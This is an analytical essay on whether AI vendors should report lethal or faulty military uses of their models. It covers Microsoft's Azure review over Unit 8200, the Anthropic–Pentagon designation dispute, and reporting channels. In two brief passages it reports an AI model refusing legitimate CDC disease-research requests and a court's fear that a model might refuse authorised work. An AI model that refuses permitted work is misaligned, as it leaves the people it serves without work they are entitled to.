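On 6 August 2025 the *Guardian* and two partner outlets reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, had been storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls a day on Microsoft's Azure cloud since 2022. Ara, a Catalan newspaper, said the reporters drew on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli military intelligence. Sources said the stored calls had helped the unit prepare air strikes and identify bombing targets, according to Arab News' *Israel's Unit 8200 used Microsoft cloud* (2025). Microsoft had told the *Guardian* it had "no information" about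 the kind of data the unit planned to store, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Media response*.

Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. About six weeks later, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had disabled some of the ministry's cloud storage and AI services. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025), he said the investigators had examined financial statements, emails, messages and other business records, but never the customer's content. Those records supported parts of the *Guardian*'s reporting. Smith thanked the newspaper because some of its sources "had information we could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments". By Smith's account, the obstacle was a promise to customers, whereas Anthropic lacks technical access to Claude Gov. Microsoft has not said whether encryption would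 also have prevented it from reading the files.

| Question | What Microsoft reported from its own records | What journalists' sources added |
|---|---|---|
| How much did the military use? | It cited storage consumption and AI use, without figures | Amounts and growth, from internal data |
| Where was the data? | In the Netherlands | On Microsoft's servers in Europe |
| What was the data? | Not stated | Recordings of Palestinians' phone calls |
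| Who used the services? | "A unit" within the ministry | Unit 8200 |
| Did they contribute to strikes? | No evidence in May; the later findings do not address it | Calls helped to identify bombing targets |

The table may understate what Microsoft knew, since some of the journalists' evidence came from inside the company. Microsoft's May review had also examined documents and interviewed staff, but it missed what the second inquiry found. The company said the newspaper had raised "additional and precise allegations". Investigators who knew which unit, servers and kind of data to look for could search the emails and bills for them. The investigators in May had been looking more broadly for any misuse of Microsoft's products in the war.

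Switching off the services had limited effect, even in a cloud that Microsoft controlled. SecurityWeek reported that the Israeli military had hundreds of other Azure subscriptions, and that Microsoft would not tell the Associated Press how it would stop the unit from moving its work to one of them. An Israeli security official said the decision did not damage the military's capabilities. Microsoft later noted press reports that the ministry planned to move the data to a competitor, whose staff would have to discover the same facts themselves.

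Microsoft closed the matter in June 2026. Its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* reports unchanged findings and promises stricter reviews before national security contracts, a new channel for employees' concerns, and a closer look at how the company manages security clearances in some countries outside the United States. Warner's question about cleared engineers had raised much the same problem with clearances. The Decoder, a technology news site, pointed out that nobody had examined the military's data and that the summary left out recent departures from Microsoft's Israeli branch. The branch's general manager, Alon Haimovich, left in May 2026, and Ynet's *What is happening at Microsoft Israel?* attributed his departure directly to a company review of the branch's ties to the defence establishment.

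### What each supplier could truthfully report

A company that runs its model in a public or government cloud could report how much a military customer used it, when, and through which services. The Pentagon has already published such figures for GenAI.mil, reporting more than 1.3 million users and tens of millions of prompts in five months. These numbers can show a surge at the start of a war, but not how many of the prompts concerned targets.

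A vendor with filters could estimate what its model is used for, but the estimate would need checking. Suppose a military customer sends 10 million prompts, of which 50,000 concern targeting. A filter that catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag about 147,000 prompts, of which only 47,500 concern targeting. The vendor could truthfully report 147,000 flags and still leave readers thinking that targeting prompts were about three times as common as they were. To correct the estimate, someone would have to read a sample of the prompts, which on a classified network would require a clearance and permission.

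For a model like Claude Gov, the vendor could report which version it delivered and when, the results of its own tests, and the problems customers raised. It might infer the volume of use from its revenue. Anthropic cannot collect the monitor's risk scores itself, but the government holds them and could share monthly totals without revealing any prompts. A vendor that publishes open weights could perhaps report how many times people downloaded the model, but might not know that an army was among them.

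None of this would connect a model's answer to a death. If OpenAI's filters had logged the request about the clinic, the log would contain the coordinates and a paragraph calling the building an "active militia headquarters", but it would not show that an analyst deleted "active", that an officer approved the entry after 50 seconds, or that an aircraft dropped a bomb two days later. An engineer with security clearance could still search the log for the coordinates of a strike already in the news to check whether anyone had asked the model about that place beforehand. A match would show only that someone had consulted the model, and the lack of a match would prove little, because the military's software might identify a building by a target number instead of coordinates.

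The integrator is much better placed. Because Maven handles the whole target entry on one platform, Palantir's engineers might be able to trace an answer as far as the approval if the military gave them access. They would still depend on the military's records to learn about the strike itself and who died in it.

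## Whether vendors should report lethal uses

Anthropic is the only vendor publicly known to have asked how the military used its model in a particular operation. Its dispute with the Pentagon was mostly about what the military may do with Claude, but it is still the only real-world test of how a government treats a vendor that asks such questions.

### The question about the Maduro raid

Under Secretary Emil Michael gave the government's account in a memo of 2 March 2026, writing that Anthropic's leaders had questioned, during active operations, a use of Claude that their contract clearly permitted. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of a later court ruling on the blog Bot Mutiny, quotes him as writing that this raised "material doubts" about whether the company would disable its software.

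Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding. The contractor its executive had asked was Palantir, according to press reports in the court record. Chief executive Dario Amodei then told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the use, before the Pentagon took any action against the company. The government does not dispute this, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

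The government's record does not show what worried the executive. It is normal for a supplier to ask whether its product can do a task reliably, but asking whether the raid was right comes closer to what Michael feared. The judges in both of Anthropic's lawsuits had to rule without knowing which kind of question the executive had asked.

### The demand for "all lawful uses"

According to the court's chronology, the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use months before Anthropic's question. The Congressional Research Service, relying on press reports, described the demand as a result of that question. In autumn 2025, while the two sides were discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei argued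 that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He objected to mass surveillance on the grounds that existing law did not anticipate how much AI could learn about people.

Neither restriction applies to a strike that a person approves, and the court record contains no sign that Anthropic wanted to report strikes to anybody. Michael did accuse the company of seeking an "approval role" in operations, based on a meeting on 4 December 2025 at which, he said, Anthropic's leaders told officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of its limits. If his account is accurate, his complaint was reasonable, because a commander should not have to wait for a company's answer during an operation.

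Defense Secretary Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them. He said that if Anthropic did not accept his terms by 27 February, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a law for compelling companies to meet defence needs, to obtain Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. Trump issued his order to stop using its products on the day of the deadline, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain risk designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. Anthropic received the formal notice on 4 March, the same day that Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement.

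### Two courts, two rulings

Hegseth relied on two laws that let the government exclude a risky supplier. Lawfare identified only one publicly reported earlier use of either law, in September 2025. Anthropic challenged the two resulting designations in separate courts.

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation, along with Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. The law behind that designation covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. She held that a supplier does not become an adversary by asking probing questions or insisting on contract terms, and that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public.

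The federal appeals court in Washington, which had the other case, declined in April to suspend the designation while it considered the matter. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against the danger of managing the Pentagon's AI supply during a war. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that two of the three judges at the May hearing questioned whether a court could second-guess Hegseth. The third, Karen Henderson, called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

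On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The law, passed in 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the company's motives were irrelevant. Anthropic could not switch off a deployed model, but it shapes every new version through training, and the Pentagon cannot keep using an old one forever. Katsas concluded that the department "reasonably feared" the company might design Claude to refuse work the Pentagon considered authorised (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). He also described the "deeply sobering prospect" of models shutting down during important operations (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Henderson wrote in dissent that Anthropic's replacement would now have to accept the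 secretary's demands or risk the same label.

According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, so the ruling does not make asking a question sufficient grounds for exclusion. But because motive is irrelevant under the majority's reading, good faith would not be a defence for a vendor if officials took its question as a sign that the next model might refuse their requests. A cautious company lawyer would probably advise against asking.

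Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also warned that American companies could face punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would take the case, because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work.

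### Reports to the public

A vendor could in principle report lethal uses to the public, Congress, an inspector general, or the customer, and American law treats each differently.

Public reports face the most obstacles. Anyone who discloses classified defence information without authority can go to prison, and a company that does so can lose the clearance it needs for the work. A standard clause in Pentagon contracts also forbids contractors to release unclassified information about a contract or related programme without written approval, unless the information is already public or comes from fundamental research. Individual AI agreements may differ, and most of their terms are secret. A vendor can still publish tests of its commercial model, which may share faults with the military version.

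The nearest precedent is the transparency report. After Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013, technology companies wanted to show customers how rarely the government demanded their data, but secrecy orders prevented them from publishing the numbers. The Justice Department agreed in January 2014 to let companies publish them in bands, and Congress put a version of the deal into law in 2015. A company can choose among several formats, the coarsest of which uses bands of 1,000 starting at 0–999. Twitter sued for the right to publish exact figures, and a federal appeals court ruled against it in 2023.

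Reporting lethal uses in bands would conceal a lot. If eight AI vendors each reported 0–999 lethal uses, the true total could be anything from zero to 7,992. A band also would not distinguish correct strikes from mistaken ones. More fundamentally, a vendor like Anthropic could not count lethal uses the way an email company counts the orders it receives, because it does not receive the military's requests. The Pentagon would have to supply the number, and it could just as well publish it directly.

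Two features of the precedent do apply to AI. After years of treating the whole subject as secret, the government accepted that companies could safely disclose some information if they rounded the numbers and delayed publication. The law also permits reports without requiring them. A similar law for AI could let a vendor publish how many military customers use its models for targeting and how many faults it has reported and fixed, since the vendor would know at least some of those numbers itself.

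### Reports to Congress

A company may tell a member of Congress anything unclassified that its contract does not restrict, and a committee can subpoena the rest. A defence contractor may not punish employees for telling a member or committee staff about a violation of law related to the contract or about a substantial and specific danger to public safety. Those employees must still send classified information through secure channels to someone with clearance and a reason to receive it, and the agency that controls the information usually wants to decide who that is.

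Congress can learn about a supplier's business from the government, as it does with arms sales. The executive must formally notify Congress before a large sale of weapons to a foreign state, usually 30 days ahead, or 15 for close allies. When a manufacturer sells directly to the foreign buyer, it provides the details in its licence application and the State Department sends the notice. If the government later learns that a buyer may have substantially violated the terms of use, the president must also report that to Congress. In January 2007 the State Department told Congress that Israel may have broken its agreements by firing American cluster munitions into Lebanon the year before.

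This arrangement would suit sales of AI to foreign armed forces. Congress got no notice of Microsoft's services to the Israeli military because general cloud services and language models mostly fall outside the list of military goods that triggers one. Congress could require a notice when a vendor knows that a foreign force will use its model for targeting. The rule would be less useful for American strikes, because the Pentagon is both the buyer and the body that would have to report misuse.

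Precedent favours leaving strike notices to the state. Lockheed Martin does not notify Congress when one of its missiles kills someone, and few people think it should, since only the air force knows where the missile went. The comparison is weaker when the product proposed the target, because the manufacturer then knows something about a mistaken strike that the air force may not know.

### Reports to an inspector general

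An inspector general's staff have the security clearances that newspaper readers lack. Since 2008, companies with larger federal contracts have had to disclose to the inspector general credible evidence of fraud, bribery, conflicts of interest or overcharging connected with the contract. The rule does not cover deaths, so it does not require an integrator to report that its search tool helped to get a clinic bombed.

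Congress has required some contractors to report violence. In September 2007 guards from Blackwater, a security company working for the State Department, killed 17 Iraqi civilians in Baghdad's Nisour Square. The defence act passed a few months later ordered rules for private security contractors in combat zones. Under these rules, contractors must report to the military or the embassy whenever their staff fire a weapon, come under fire, kill or injure someone, or destroy property. They must also cooperate with investigators.

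The rule works in theory because a guard knows that he has fired, but a vendor has no comparable event to report. The integrator's engineers who work beside targeting staff are most like the guard, so a similar duty would make more sense for Palantir than for Anthropic.

Blackwater's history also shows that reports achieve little if nobody acts on them. Weeks after the company's guards killed 17 people at Nisour Square, House investigators used its own incident records to count at least 195 shootings since 2005. The guards had fired first in more than 80% of them, and the records already showed this pattern before the Nisour Square killings.

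A reporting duty on companies would have to address the problem Senator Warner raised, that an engineer may know a secret the chief executive is not allowed to hear. Companies that hold a facility clearance must already have a senior manager cleared to the same level, and Congress could make that person responsible for the reports. An engineer could also report to the inspector general without going through the company, and the law that protects defence contractors' staff covers such reports except at the intelligence agencies.

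### Reports to the customer about faults

The fourth kind of report concerns a flaw in the model rather than a particular death. A vendor that finds a defect tells the customer, as the maker of an aircraft part would. Secrecy laws do not prevent this, because the customer already knows how it uses the model.

In 2025, the exchange worked in the other direction. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests, presumably because questions about dangerous diseases resembled misuse. When Anthropic heard about the refusals, it worked with its partners and the government to fix them. The agency easily noticed the refusals, but a date missing from a fluent summary is harder to notice, so a vendor's own tests are more likely to find it.

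Defence contractors already have to report within 72 hours when they discover that hackers have got into a network holding sensitive Pentagon data. They must also preserve images of the affected systems for at least 90 days and give investigators access on request. Subcontractors have the same duties. The contract clause states that a report is not in itself evidence of poor security, which removes one reason to keep quiet.

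Almost all of that also applies to model faults. The deadline is worth copying because the harm accumulates. At the Iran campaign's pace of about 325 targets a day, by the Pentagon's count, a fault that spoiled one entry in a hundred would spoil about ten in 72 hours and nearly a hundred in a month. The rule on preserving evidence would give investigators the model version they need. A duty on subcontractors would matter too, because a vendor like Anthropic may deal with the Pentagon only through an integrator.

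Defining a fault is harder than defining an intrusion. Every language model makes mistakes, and a vendor that reported each one would overwhelm the customer. A workable trigger might be a repeatable error that makes the model clearly worse at a task than the vendor's tests had indicated. In the case of the hypothetical clinic, the vendor might report that the model often describes past uses of a building as current when it receives reports without dates. That notice would reveal no secrets, and a Pentagon engineer could use it to check whether Maven's search tool kept the dates.

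The Pentagon would also have to send information back to the vendor. It could turn a mistaken strike into an unclassified test case, with an invented town and invented reports, and ask the vendor to reproduce the error. Without such cases, the vendor can look only for faults it thinks of itself.

### The case for a duty on vendors

The most popular argument for vendor reporting is that vendors earn money from military contracts, and people usually expect those who profit from a dangerous activity to bear some responsibility for it. This is probably also the weakest argument, because it applies equally to companies that sell jet fuel to the military. Profit is a better reason to make vendors help pay for compensation or investigations than to make them report.

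Vendors' knowledge is a much stronger reason for them to report. A fuel company would not know why a bomb hit a clinic, but a model's developer knows what it trained the model to do and where the model fails in testing. It also hears from customers in other fields. A hospital or law firm might discover, months before an intelligence analyst does, that a model treats old documents as current, and the vendor may be the only organisation able to connect the two cases.

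Human rights standards support the same conclusion. Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, companies should avoid contributing to abuses and try to prevent harm directly linked to their products, even if they did not contribute to it. A company whose operations carry a risk of severe harm should also report formally on how it deals with that risk. The principles are not legally binding. Reports under them should not endanger people or breach legitimate commercial confidentiality, so a vendor could comply by describing its checks on military customers without mentioning any strikes.

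The same standards can push a vendor to leave, because a company that cannot use its influence on a customer to prevent or reduce serious harm is supposed to consider ending the relationship. A vendor that leaves has no further uses to report, and the customer will probably buy from a rival.

### The case against it

The best argument against vendor reporting is that elected officials should decide on the use of force, because voters can remove a president or members of Congress but not Dario Amodei or Sam Altman. Thayer (2026), a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, made a version of this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, after Judge Lin's decision. He also filed a brief on the government's side in the appeal. He wrote that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that a vendor that "reserves control"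 over lawful military uses creates uncertainty in operations. Lawfare thought the designation had serious legal problems but accepted that Claude raised some concerns about reliability as a vendor.

These are good reasons to deny a company a veto. They are much weaker against a report, which goes out after the strike and leaves the decision with the commander. The Anthropic dispute blurred the difference between a report and a veto because the company that asked about an operation also wrote the usage limits and trained the next model. Congress could separate the two by requiring vendors to report faults and forbidding them to cut off service during an operation because of something they learned through that reporting. An argument from democracy also supports sending reports to Congress, whose members, like the president, are elected.

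The separation would never be complete, because knowing about lethal uses gives a company leverage. Microsoft switched off some of its services to the Israeli military after learning more about how the military was using them. Engineers who learned that their model had helped to kill children by mistake might refuse to work on the next version. Governments have some reason to worry about this, but they could reduce the risk by making fewer such mistakes and admitting them sooner.

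Critics also say that vendors lack context. Even a vendor that could read every prompt might report a lawful strike as a crime, or miss a crime because the prompt looked routine. This is a convincing objection to asking vendors whether strikes were lawful, but it does not apply to reports that a model confuses old information with new.

The danger to operations is a reason not to publish a technical weakness in a model, but reporting it to the Pentagon over a classified network would help protect soldiers who rely on the model.

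### What employees and shareholders have demanded

Employees and investors have pressed companies to disclose voluntarily what no law requires them to. In 2025, a group of Microsoft workers campaigned for the company to end its contracts with the Israeli military, disclose its ties and allow an independent audit. The workers disrupted company events and occupied offices, and Microsoft dismissed several of them. It is hard to say how much the workers achieved alone, because newspaper reporting prompted the company's second review, which was more productive than its first.

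In February 2025, Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons. The *Financial Times* reported that April that about 300 staff at its DeepMind laboratory in London were seeking to join a union, partly over military contracts. Such campaigns usually aim to stop the work, but a demand for information might attract colleagues who support selling to the military and want to know when their model fails.

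In 2026, OpenAI and Google employees, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting their competitor Anthropic in the Washington case. In the California case, 38 employees of major AI companies told Judge Lin that the government's measures would discourage open debate among the people who best understand the technology and its potential for "catastrophic misuse". The employees were defending the freedom to speak about risks in general, and neither brief created a channel for reporting a particular strike.

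In 2025, more than 60 Microsoft investors proposed that the company publish an assessment of how well its human rights checks prevented customers from misusing its AI and cloud services. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, one of the company's largest shareholders, said it would vote in favour. The proposal failed at the annual meeting that December. Such votes are advisory, so even a majority could not have forced the company to publish.

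The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket also lists a brief for Anthropic from investors and allied groups, including the Nathan Cummings Foundation, Omidyar Network, the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility and the American Federation of Teachers. But shareholder votes are of little use at a company with no public shareholders, and Reuters reported in September that Anthropic was still awaiting its stock market listing. Once listed, a company must tell investors about risks that could affect its value, which would probably include a dispute with the Pentagon. It might never disclose a mistaken strike, because the bombing of one clinic is unlikely to be material to a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

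### Voluntary reports or a legal duty

A vendor that reports voluntarily risks losing its customer to one that does not. Hegseth made this point when he reminded Amodei of the other vendors. After the designation, a partner that had a multi-million-dollar contract with Anthropic switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which has nothing to do with weapons. Anthropic told Judge Lin that the full measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. The dispute was over usage limits, not a report, but other vendors can see how much money they could lose by angering the same customer.

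The commercial interest in hiding faults is just as strong. A published fault helps competitors, worries investors, and could become evidence in a lawsuit. The pressure to hide faults is greatest when the errors are most serious, since few companies want the public to associate their chatbot with a child's death. If reporting is voluntary, vendors will tend to report faults they have already fixed.

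A law requiring every vendor to report lethal uses would remove the penalty for being the first to do so. It would also protect companies in their dealings with the Pentagon, because executives are harder to portray as hostile when the law requires them to ask questions. The three senators' bills would not create this duty, since they place their requirements on the Secretary of Defense. An incident repository that relied only on military reports would miss faults that vendors find in their own laboratories.

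A duty to report known faults gives companies an incentive not to look for them. The table gives an invented example of two vendors whose models do the same task.

| | Vendor A | Vendor B |
|---|---|---|
| True error rate | 1% | 2% |
| Questions in the vendor's own tests | 2,000 | 100 |
| Errors it would expect to find and report | 20 | 2 |
| Errors expected in a shared test of 1,000 questions | 10 | 20 |

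Vendor B's model is twice as likely to be wrong, but its reports make it look ten times better. A buyer who punished vendors for reporting errors would drop the better model. The government could learn from comparing vendors' reports only if the law set a minimum amount of testing or let the government give every vendor the same test.

Voluntary reporting need not wait for Congress, and a company that wants to help may write a fuller and franker report than one whose lawyers are trying to satisfy a statute. The pilots' reports that Senator Kelly took as a model are also voluntary, but an airline does not lose its passengers when one of its crews files one. An AI vendor that reports a fault could lose the Pentagon's business, so it would need protection like the pilots', such as a rule that the Pentagon may not exclude a company for doing so.

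The Constitution also limits how Congress could write the duty. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that California probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they defined categories such as hate speech. A requirement to send the government facts about a defective product would be much easier to defend in court than a requirement to publish an opinion on whether a strike was justified. This is another reason to confine the duty to faults.

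A duty on vendors would also fail for open-weight models that an army installed without the developer's knowledge, or for a foreign developer that ignored an American statute. In both cases, the integrator that put the model into the targeting software could take over the duty to test it and report its faults. If the military installed the model itself, there would be no company to report.
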